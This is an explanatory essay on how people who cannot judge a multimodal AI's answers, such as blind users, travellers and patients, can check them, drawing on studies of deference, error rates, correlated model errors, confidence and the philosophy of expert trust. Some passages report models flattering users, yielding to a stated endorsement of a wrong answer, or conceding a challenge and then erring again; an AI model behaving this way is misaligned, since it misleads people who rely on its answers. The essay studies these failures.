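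Part of the advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step, but the advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this. It was no longer significant when they kept only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right, or both wrong, in every format, although this removed many of the cases where the format could have mattered. The step-by-step version misdiagnosed only four of the 20 cases, so the figures for how often people followed its wrong diagnoses depend heavily on those four.

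The study suggests that experts only partly resist the AI's mistakes. In two formats, radiologists rejected most wrong diagnoses but still followed about three in ten. When they saw five named possibilities, they usually followed the top one even when it was wrong. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in an AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses. An explanation can therefore reassure experts too, whether or not it helps them catch mistakes.

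### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both of Xu and colleagues' experiments, people in half of the conditions judged each photograph before seeing the AI's answer. In the other half, they saw the answer first and reconsidered after the researchers had hidden it. By the second judgement everyone had seen the same information, and the order made no clear difference to overall accuracy.

Showing the AI's answer first may have increased deference. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but this could be chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, for those who also saw a language model's explanation. According to the preprint's abstract, both groups had worse outcomes when the AI came first and was wrong. The published abstract, which Stanford University lists, contains only the weaker claim that this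 order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions shown before physicians had formed a view improved their diagnoses, while suggestions shown afterwards barely helped. Both effects could be real, since people who haven't made up their minds are more open to both right and wrong answers. Showing the AI's suggestion first would therefore do more good if the AI is accurate and more harm if it isn't.

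Judging the photograph before seeing the AI's answer probably protects an expert more than a lay user, because the expert's judgement contains information that the AI's answer doesn't. A lay user can decide that his mole looks harmless before he sends the photograph, but if he is guessing, his judgement gives him little reason to reject a wrong answer.

### From the experiment to a chat model

The lay participants had an easier task than the man in some ways. They saw high-resolution photographs, had just read a lesson on melanoma and knew that only two answers were possible. The man has to decide whether to see a doctor, and his mole might be neither melanoma nor an ordinary mole. But he knows that it has darkened since last summer, a warning sign that a single photograph can't show, while the participants had no information about the patients.

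The study's AI also differed from a typical chat model, which usually makes the diagnosis as well as explaining it, and may be less accurate than a classifier trained on skin photographs. A chat model may even name a disease when it has received no photograph. However, it can express doubt or decline to answer, which the researchers had told GPT-4V not to do. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and newer models may explain their answers more carefully. But a better-written explanation of a wrong diagnosis would be no easier for lay users to judge.

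### Medical warnings in answers about images

A model can also warn users that it is not a doctor. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou sent 500 skin photographs, 500 mammograms and 500 chest X-rays in early 2025 to models released between 2023 and 2025. With each skin photograph they asked, "What does this image of my skin mean?" They counted a warning only if the model said that it was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace medical advice.

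One study reports that warnings fell from 19.6% of answers for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit the study's own results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave warnings with 26.0% to 68.8% of answers, depending on the type of image, and the four 2025 models average about 10%.

Warnings still became less common within each company. For skin photographs, OpenAI's rate fell from 11.8% with GPT-4 Turbo to zero with GPT-4.5, and xAI's from 3.3% to zero. Google's fell from 33.8% to 26.0%, and Anthropic's from at least 15% to 3.1%. But the study did not count "see a dermatologist" as a warning. That advice matters more to the man with the mole than a reminder that he is talking to software, and the study doesn't show whether models gave it less often.

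In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often ten chat models included advice to consult a doctor when answering questions about back pain. In tests in November 2025, this advice appeared in 82.8% of answers to typed questions but in only 28% of answers about cases with spine scans. The researchers suggest that developers' safety training concentrates on text, so an image may not trigger the same caution. However, they used only five image cases, and some of these asked for a radiology report, where such advice is less natural than in an answer to a patient.

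Other requests produce far more warnings. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o included a warning in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 76.8% and Claude in 60.0%. Sharma and colleagues, however, found almost none from late versions of GPT-4o. The reported rate evidently depends on the wording of the question, the model version and what researchers count as a warning.

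More warnings might not change much. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 people 15 written chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and rashes. Warnings had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, and it can't isolate the effect of the warnings because their wording varied and everyone saw the answers in the same order.

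A warning on every answer can encourage general caution, but a warning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it appears more often on the wrong ones. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used written descriptions of eye problems, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a warning had almost no relation to the share that were potentially harmful. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes tell people clearly not to rely heavily on a particular answer. A lay user could act on such a warning without medical knowledge if the model could identify its doubtful answers.

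## Checks that do not require expertise

People who can't judge an answer can still test it before they act on it. A blind cook can photograph a tin again, and a man with a mole can send his picture of it to another model. Most such checks give users whichever of these they lack: access to the input, an understanding of the output, or a standard for judging the answer.

| Check | What it supplies | What it costs | What it can't catch |
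|---|---|---|---|
| **Asking for a transcript or description first** | Some access, by showing what the model took from the input | One more request and some reading | Wrong conclusions from a correct transcript |
| **Taking another photograph** | Access, if the earlier picture was poor | A minute or so, and help with aiming for some users | Misreadings of clear print, and gaps in the model's knowledge |
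| **Asking again in other words** | Only a comparison | One more request | Mistakes the model repeats |
| **Asking a second model** | Only a comparison | Another app, which also receives the user's data | Mistakes both models make |
| **Looking for an outside source** | The standard | Minutes to hours | Misreadings of the user's own picture or recording |
| **Asking a person** | Whatever the person has and the user lacks | Waiting, some privacy and sometimes money | Whatever the person doesn't know or notice |

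For translations, back-translation and question-and-answer tables also give the user some understanding of the output.

### Transcripts and new photographs

Asking a model for the exact words of a document before asking what they mean helps the user separate what the model read from how it interpreted it. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* used an app to read a work document that gave a due date as "10/01". The app gave the date as October 1st, but it was January 10th. If the app had read out the digits, the participant could have asked a colleague which number was the month.

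Exact text also preserves mistakes that are easy to spot. Other participants had learned to hear "dot corn" as "dot com" and "Heetos" as "Cheetos". A language model can hide such mistakes by rewriting the text as a smooth sentence.

However, a blind user can't compare the transcript with the label, and even a sighted user can't be sure the model based its answer on the transcript.

Another photograph helps when the earlier one was blurred or badly framed, but getting a good one can take some effort. Microsoft's app Seeing AI tells blind users which edges of a document are in view, but not which way to move the phone or how far. One participant said this felt like a game. Another had to keep turning a prescription bottle because the text ran around it.

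### How blind people catch errors

Blind people are the best-studied group of users who must check answers they can't judge directly. *Misfitting With AI* draws on 26 interviews from autumn 2023. All the participants used Seeing AI, and seven also used Be My AI, a newer app built on OpenAI's GPT-4.

Many users had learned an app's weaknesses by trying it on things they already knew. One person used Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it named brands the bar didn't sell. Such a test shows how far to trust an app in general, but not whether any particular answer is right.

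Users can check a particular answer by touch or sound. An app described one participant's shopping as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the participant felt the cellophane and recognised a three-pack of corn on the cob. In *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 Be My AI users who also used sounds and their memory of a space when a description failed.

Another participant wanted to give family members the extension number of a work phone. Be My AI read out a number, but when the participant dialled it, the call went to the school counsellor's line. Acting on an answer is a good test when a mistake wastes only a minute, but not when it could cause harm, as it could if someone took tablets to test the reading of a medicine label.

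The same participant told Be My AI that the extension was wrong, and it apologised. When someone else questioned its description of a white cane as a hiking pole, it repeated the error. A model's reaction to a challenge is therefore poor evidence of whether its answer was right. It may repeat a wrong answer, or it may agree with a complaint and then make a new mistake, as Claude did in its conversation with Elavsky and Bearfield.

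### Two weeks of questions about photographs

Interviews can't show how many errors people miss. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind and low-vision people each use an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024, and collected their photographs and the app's answers. The app described every photograph in one sentence and then took questions. The researchers judged its replies to 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs.

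| What the app did | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered correctly** | 311 | 56.6% |
| **Left something out but said nothing false** | 35 | 6.4% |
| **Mixed true and false information** | 43 | 7.8% |
| **Gave only false information** | 79 | 14.4% |
| **Declined to answer** | 59 | 10.8% |
| **Ignored the question or failed to respond** | 22 | 4.0% |

Of the replies, 22.2% contained false information. Participants nevertheless gave the app an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trust, and only 26 of their 446 ratings were below 3. Low ratings typically followed errors that participants discovered straight away, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould. The app said no, but a friend nearby could see the mould. Without the friend, the participant might have rated that answer as trustworthy.

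Another participant gradually stopped cross-checking as the app kept giving accurate answers. But the app was not equally accurate at everything. While 91.8% of its opening descriptions contained no invented details, 34.6% of its replies to questions about text and graphics contained something false, such as a wrong cooking time or a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Someone who has come to trust the app's descriptions may also trust its answers about doses, which are much less reliable.

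The participants were all experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current apps probably make fewer errors, but users would then have fewer reminders to check.

### Asking the same model again

A model picks its words partly by chance, so it may answer the same question differently a second time. Rewording the question can also change the answer. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives the example of someone asking Google's Gemini about an outfit. Gemini said the clothes didn't really match when asked "Do they match?", but called them a fairly standard casual combination when asked whether they went well together.

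If the answer changes when the user asks again, the user has learned with little effort not to rely on it. An unchanged answer is less informative, because a model that is wrong about a plant or a pill will tend to repeat the error. It's better to ask again in a new chat, since the old one contains the earlier answer and the model may stay consistent with it.

Asking the model to confirm a guess is also an unreliable check. In the diary study, participants asked the app 104 questions of this kind, such as whether a particular thing was in the picture, and it answered 68.3% correctly.

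Follow-up questions can also miss details that the AI left out. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) had ten blind and low-vision people listen to descriptions of 3D computer models, ask questions about them and build copies in clay. Sighted researchers stood in for the AI, using prepared scripts. The participants formed a general impression of each object but struggled to specify changes to it, because they needed to know about features they had not known to ask about.

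The blind cook has the same difficulty. He knows that labels list allergens, so he can ask whether this one lists nuts, but he is unlikely to ask whether the shop has put a recall sticker on the tin. "What else is printed on the tin?" is a better question, though the model may still leave out the sticker.

### Comparing several descriptions

Some participants in *Misfitting With AI* checked an answer by trying another app, but this didn't always settle the question. When one person photographed a room, one app identified an object as a clock and another identified it as a hat, and the participant couldn't tell whether either was right.

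Chen and colleagues tested whether a better display of such differences would help. They chose nine pictures likely to cause trouble, including a blurred medicine bottle, a map and a chart. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each described every picture three times. Fifteen blind people had up to four minutes per picture to point out claims that seemed unreliable. They had one description for three of the pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and a combined description ("the chair is red or pink") with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed for the rest.

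| | One description | List of nine | Combined description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong or speculative claims correctly flagged** | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| **Sound claims wrongly flagged** | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| **All claims flagged, per picture** | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| **Average reliability rating, out of 7** | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants raised more false alarms when they saw several descriptions, but false alarms did not make up a larger share of what they flagged. They also caught more errors, partly because nine descriptions contain more claims than one and so probably more mistakes to find. The pictures were unusually difficult, so the fall in the reliability rating was appropriate, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would still trust good descriptions of easy pictures.

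Differences between the descriptions prompted nearly all of the flags, 97 of 101 with the list and 112 of 118 with the combined version. Participants would therefore probably have missed an error that appeared in all nine descriptions. One participant also flagged a correct statement about Romania on the map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

Reading nine descriptions also takes time and memory, especially with a screen reader, which reads them one after another. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list too much to process, and 11 liked the summary best. But another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the summary and could make its own mistakes.

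### What agreement between two models is worth

Suppose a user has two models that each answer 90% of the user's questions correctly, and relies on an answer only when both models give it. How often such an answer is right depends on whether the models tend to fail on the same questions.

Assume first that their errors are independent and that two wrong answers coincide one time in five. Out of 1,000 questions, A gets 900 right, and B gets 90% of those right too, which makes 810. A gets 100 wrong, and B gets ten of those wrong as well. On two of these ten, both models give the same wrong answer. They therefore agree 812 times, and the agreed answer is right 810 times:

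810 ÷ (810 + 2) = 99.8%

Now suppose that B repeats 60 of A's 100 errors, corrects 30 and gives a different wrong answer to the remaining ten. B is still right 900 times in all. Since 30 of those are questions that A got wrong, the models are both right on 870:

870 ÷ (870 + 60) = 93.5%

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 810 | 870 |
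| Both wrong, with the same answer | 2 | 60 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 8 | 10 |
| One right and one wrong | 180 | 60 |
| **Share of agreed answers that are right** | **99.8%** | **93.5%** |

If the models' errors are independent, their agreement cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to about 0.2%. The chance falls only to 6.5% if they share errors, even though they then agree more often and so seem more reassuring.

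Disagreement is a useful warning in both cases. When the models disagree, A is wrong slightly more than half the time, compared with one time in ten overall. But disagreement exposes only 40 of A's 100 mistakes when the models share errors, and 98 when their errors are independent.

### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

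These percentages leave out questions that only one of the two models got wrong. The same calculation gives 60 out of 70, or 86%, for the shared-error example, which is more pessimistic than either leaderboard's average. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The value of agreement also depends on how often both models are wrong, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured this for questions about pictures, using 17 open models from eight families (series built on a similar design, such as Qwen2.5-VL). The correlation between two models' scores, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always succeed and fail together, averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families.

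These measurements allow a rough estimate for two models that are each right 90% of the time. Write *r* for the correlation, *b* for the share of questions that both models get wrong, and *s* for the share of those on which they give the same wrong answer:

*b* = 0.01 + 0.09 × *r*

chance that an agreed answer is right = (0.8 + *b*) ÷ (0.8 + *b* + *b* × *s*)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.53, as for models from different families. Both are then wrong about 5.8% of the time. If they give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, an answer they agree on is right about 96% of the time. With a correlation of 0.67, as for models within a family, that falls to about 95%. These figures are only a guide, because they combine a measurement from pictures with one from text, and Bugaud's models were less than 90% accurate. Some of the correlation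 may also come from ambiguous questions that no model could answer well.

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *s* is 100%. If the man with the mole asks two models from different families whether the mole is dangerous, the same calculation gives about 94%. Matching answers are better evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers, as with a telephone number.

Other research is more encouraging for mixing models. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between models with different designs, and high correlations between models with the same design, on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. The size of the benefit evidently depends on the models and the questions, but both studies support choosing a second model from another family.

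Users can't always tell which models are related. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which had no publicly stated connection that the researchers knew of, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both failed. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Checking one leading model's answer with another may therefore catch fewer errors than users would expect from two different brands.

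Several models may give the same wrong answer about an image because they ignore it and give the answer that the question makes most likely. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six cases in which three separately trained models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence while making little use of the image. The researchers selected these cases because all three models had failed, so the cases don't show how common this is.

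Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Bugaud calculated that the 17 models had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters. On one test, a weighted vote among them scored 86.7%, barely above the best single model's 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A lay user who sees one model disagree with 14 others has no way of knowing whether that model is right. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, sometimes with the same wrong answer.

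### Asking the model how sure it is

A user can also ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. These figures are well calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Even badly calibrated figures help if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that gives 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong is overconfident, but a user who notices the pattern can learn to distrust answers given with 85% confidence. If the model gives 95% every time, the figure doesn't help the user tell which answers are wrong.

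According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are correct. Larger models may do better, but *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found that multimodal models are often overconfident too.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal values of text models contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that the confidence the models state barely reflects it. The researchers made the stated confidence more accurate by adjusting the internal values to bring it closer to that information. Developers could use a method like this, but chat app users can't.

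These results concern text and images. With a spoken question, a single confidence percentage wouldn't show whether the uncertainty is about what the user said, the answer, or both. A long description may be mostly sound but contain one wrong number, which a single percentage wouldn't identify either.

People respond to signs of doubt, but this doesn't always help them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, cautious wording prompted five of the 24 flags raised by people who saw a single description. One participant was suspicious of a description because it said an object "appears to be" a baseball card. Another thought a description of a chart about Taylor Swift's albums was very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although that chart was among the pictures whose descriptions had the most factual errors.

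Participants in *Misfitting With AI* disagreed about whether confidence percentages would be useful. One said that a low figure for a scanned document would show when to find a person to read it instead. Another doubted that an app could produce a meaningful figure, since it can't compare its reading with the original. Warren and colleagues' larger experiment with a chatbot found that confidence labels had only a small effect on people's judgements.

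### Outside sources and other people

An outside source is a stronger check than a second model if its errors have a different origin from the first model's. The traveller in Lisbon could look up the manufacturer's English leaflet for his tablets and compare the dose with the app's translation. The manufacturer didn't use his photograph to write the leaflet, so the leaflet can't repeat the app's misreading of it. A search engine's AI summary offers less protection, because it is another model's answer.

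The user still has to find the right source and work out how it applies to their case. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* searched online for any unfamiliar brand that Seeing AI named. Such a search can reveal that a brand is invented, but a real brand may still not be the one on the package.

Another person can supply any of the three requirements, depending on who they are. A sighted neighbour can give the cook access to the label, a bilingual colleague can tell the woman what the Spanish notice says, and a doctor knows what a dangerous mole looks like. People can also answer questions about what they see. One blind participant said that if a sighted helper tells her something is blue, she can ask whether it is dark or light.

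Another person's opinion is a better check if they form it without first hearing the model's answer. A cook checking a model's reading of a label should ask his neighbour "What does this label say?" rather than "These are pears, aren't they?"

Participants in *Misfitting With AI* asked whoever was nearby about small matters, such as the colour of a shirt, and turned to trusted friends or relatives when accuracy or privacy mattered. Volunteers on Be My Eyes and paid assistants on Aira help blind people by video, but reaching someone can take time or money. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) reports that blind people are increasingly turning to AI instead of human volunteers.

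Privacy is one reason to ask a model rather than a neighbour. In the diary study, 91 of the 551 entries contained sensitive material, such as medical or financial details. But the app was unpredictable with such material. It read out one participant's letter in full, including details of salary payments, and refused to read similar information for another.

Someone who meets one requirement may not meet the others. A volunteer can read a prescription label to the cook but probably can't tell him whether the tablets are safe with his other medicines. To find that out, the cook would have to bring a pharmacist either the volunteer's reading or the box.

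## When it is reasonable to rely on an answer one cannot check

If the blind cook takes his tablets to a pharmacist, he can't check her answer any better than he could check a model's. People often rely on professionals in this way. A patient takes the drug her doctor prescribes, and a defendant answers the question a court interpreter puts to him, although neither could tell if the professional had made a mistake. If that is reasonable, relying on a multimodal model may be too, provided the user has similar grounds.

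### Why dependence on experts can be rational

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people can have good reasons to believe something without having evidence for it themselves. Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that her irregular heartbeat is harmless. The patient can't read the heart tracing, but she knows that the cardiologist trained for years and examined her. In Hardwig's terms, she has good reasons to believe that the cardiologist has good reasons to believe the heartbeat is harmless.

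His argument has four steps:

1. Nobody has the time or the ability to master the evidence for everything they believe.
2. If beliefs taken from experts were irrational for that reason, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.
3. Someone who tried to avoid this by judging everything for herself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.
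4. So it is often rational to defer to an expert, and sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it. He says a lay person may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is protecting colleagues. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that people depend on experts but denies that they do so without evidence. The disagreement makes little difference to a patient deciding whether to take a tablet.

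Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on each other must end with someone who has the evidence. A dermatologist who calls a mole harmless has looked at it, but when a chat model gives the same answer from a photograph, nobody with medical training has looked at the mole. The chain then has to end with people who have tested the model and found that it usually answers such questions correctly. Anyone relying on the model's answer needs a reason to think that such tests exist and that they cover photographs like the one they submitted.

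### Is a fluent argument evidence?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that Hardwig makes a lay person's trust look blind, even though she can often find evidence about the expert. He wrote that a novice choosing between two experts who disagree can look at their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. A user can look for the same five kinds of evidence about a model. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticises Goldman's approach, and Goldman himself called the novice's situation "often daunting".

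A novice can't judge most of the technical claims in an expert's argument, but Goldman suggests that she can learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the best explanation may be that the first knows more. He warns that quick, polished replies are a poor sign of expertise, because a well-coached witness can give them too.

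This inference is even weaker with a language model, because training makes the model fluent on almost any subject, including those where it is wrong. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation. Showing the model's step-by-step reasoning may make this worse. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), seeing the reasoning encourages people to view the model as intellectually superior and defer to it.

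A fluent argument would still be evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers usually came with worse arguments and the user could tell the difference. The lay participants in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment mostly couldn't tell the difference.

### Agreement, credentials and interests

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement is no evidence that he is right, however many of them there are, because they would have agreed even if he had been wrong. A second opinion counts only if the second person is more likely to agree when the first opinion is right than when it is wrong. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the first opinion is right by the ratio of these two probabilities, as with an explanation of a diagnosis.

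In the earlier example of two models that are each right 90% of the time, the odds that A's answer is right are 9 to 1 before the user asks B. If their errors are independent, B agrees with 90% of A's right answers and 2% of its wrong ones, so agreement multiplies the odds by 45. If they share errors, B agrees with about 97% of A's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.6, while agreement from one of the guru's followers would leave the odds unchanged.

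The second model may follow an earlier opinion if the user mentions it. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), researchers told models that someone had endorsed an answer. The models' accuracy rose when that answer was right and fell when it was wrong, and the shift was larger when the supposed endorser was more expert. When a high-ranking expert endorsed a wrong answer, the models also became more confident in it. If a user writes "my doctor says this is eczema", the model's agreement may add very little evidence for the diagnosis.

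Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement, since examiners award them to people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. Models can take examinations too, but a good result is weaker evidence of competence, because examiners who design tests for people take for granted abilities that a model may lack. A medical student who passes a test on X-rays has looked at the X-rays, whereas the models in the Stanford study kept most of their accuracy on medical image questions after the researchers removed the images.

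An expert's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they don't work under social or economic pressure. But their developers do work under such pressure, and developers publish many of the test results for their own models.

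A model may also favour answers that please the user. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which concerns novices using language models for machine-learning problems, argues that such flattery particularly harms novices, who struggle to verify the output. The man with the mole can reduce this risk by asking what the mole might be instead of asking the model to confirm that it is harmless.

### Benchmark scores as a track record

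Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can calculate when a solar eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe, but anyone there on the day can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. After several correct predictions, a person who knows no astronomy has good reason to believe the next one.

Users can also learn from later events whether some of a model's answers were right. A diner who orders grilled squid from a translated menu finds out when the plate arrives. The woman who sends a Spanish notice may never learn whether it was right, and a man who hears that his mole is harmless may find out only years later. Users therefore build up a record of the model's accuracy mainly on questions where they find out quickly, which may not be the ones where they most need it.

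Benchmarks could fill this gap, but a benchmark score is an average, and the user's photograph may not be typical. Suppose that 90% of the photographs in a test are clear and 10% are blurred, and that a model is right on 98% of the clear ones and 68% of the blurred ones. These numbers are made up. Its score is then:

0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 68% = 95%

A user with a blurred photograph should expect an accuracy of 68%, not 95%. Differences this large can also occur in real results, such as GPT-4.1's for product photographs with several faults.

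A benchmark score is good evidence about a particular question only if the benchmark contains enough similar inputs and the models need them to answer. The score also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Goldman argues that experts with proven records can pass on their expertise to the people they train, but a new version of a model may be less reliable than the one it replaces, as some of the newer versions in the Stanford study were. As *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* observes, many people trust a calculator over their own arithmetic. They can do so safely because its accuracy hardly varies from one ordinary sum to the next.

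### What could replace licensing and liability

A patient also benefits from arrangements that don't depend on her own judgement. A licensing body checks a doctor's training before he may practise and can later withdraw his licence. A patient harmed by his negligence may be able to sue. Doctors therefore have a reason to be careful and to refer cases they can't handle, so a licence is useful evidence even to a patient who knows no medicine.

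A chat model has no professional licence that a regulator could revoke. A court might hold its developer liable for some kinds of harm, but whether one would depends on the country and the product, and a lay user usually can't predict the outcome.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in science. Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists rely on responsible colleagues for what they can't check themselves, and that an opaque AI system breaks this arrangement because nobody understands everything it has learned. *Of Opaque Oracles* responds that researchers can rely on a system nobody fully understands, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as long as trustworthy people have shown that it works in the context where it is used. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) adds that human science never removes all uncertainty either, so demanding full transparency from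 AI may be too strict. He also argues that developers can be responsible for what an opaque system does.

These replies apply better to laboratory tools than to chat apps. AlphaFold2 has a single task, predicting protein structures, and specialists can compare its predictions with measured structures. A chat model answers questions about skin moles, tenancy law and Burmese menus, and nobody can test it on every use. The closest substitute for a licence is probably a person or organisation that takes responsibility for one use. For example, a clinic could test a translation app on its own leaflets and have a qualified translator review the results. US rules already require such a review for some health-care texts.

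### Can a model be an expert?

Lange uses the term "artificial epistemic authority" for an AI system that is more reliable than its users in some field. According to a view called preemptionism, such a system's answer should replace the user's own reasons. If the system is right 90% of the time and the user is right 70% of the time, mixing her judgement with its answer risks making her less accurate than if she simply accepted the answer.

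Lange rejects this view because the system may have missed something the user knows, and because it doesn't hesitate or show doubt in ways that would reveal a weak answer. He recommends deferring to a proven system by default, but not in these cases:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
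- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the system probably didn't consider.

The last case applies to the man with the mole if he sent only a photograph, because he knows the mole has darkened. He can add this to his question or tell a doctor. The first case is harder for him to judge, because the tasks a general chat model has been validated for are not clearly marked. Lange concludes that few current AI systems qualify as authorities, although some narrow medical-imaging systems come close. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research place more of the responsibility on developers. They argue that trustworthy systems must demonstrate competence, give answers that people can test and show good intellectual conduct.

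Other philosophers reject the comparison with human experts. *Experts or Authorities?*, by Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, argues that expertise can belong to a person who has made an AI system part of their own work, but not to the system alone. *New Publication*, a notice about the paper from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, says that AI can have at most weak authority in certain contexts. *Epistemological Fault Lines* goes further, claiming that a language model cannot form or revise beliefs and so isn't even a candidate for trust. Boisseau's *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), listed on PhilPeople, disputes the idea that experts and AI systems are both "black boxes" that deserve the same blind trust.

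Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to Boisseau in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the comparison was meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They add that a system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Their reply is convincing about reliance. A thermometer has no beliefs, yet people reasonably act on its readings. But understanding matters in unusual cases. A doctor who understands skin disease may recognise that a rash is unlike anything he has treated and send the patient to a specialist. If a system lacks this ability, a good record gives the user little reason to rely on it outside the conditions it was tested in.

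Philosophers also disagree about whether a good record is enough when nobody can explain how a system works. Baron thinks it can be, while Fan holds that this opacity rules out trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that using AI can undermine doctors' knowledge when the stakes are high, even if the system is reliable. A user can compare what they might lose if the answer is wrong with the time and money it would take to ask someone.

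### A rule for deciding when to ask someone

Write *p* for the chance that the model's answer is wrong, *L* for the average loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *C* for the cost of consulting a qualified person, including the time it takes. The user should consult someone if:

*p* × *L* > *C*

The table applies this rule to two translations, using invented numbers.

| | A menu | A dosage instruction |
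|---|---|---|
| **Chance of error** | 5% | 5% |
| **Loss if wrong** | $10 | $10,000 |
| **Expected loss** | $0.50 | $500 |
| **Cost of consulting** | $60 | $60 |
| **What to do** | Rely on the translation | Consult someone |

The model is equally accurate on the menu and the dosage, so the user can't decide whether to rely on it from accuracy alone. A $60 consultation wouldn't be worthwhile for the menu even if the translation were certain to be wrong. For the dosage, it is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.6% (60 ÷ 10,000).

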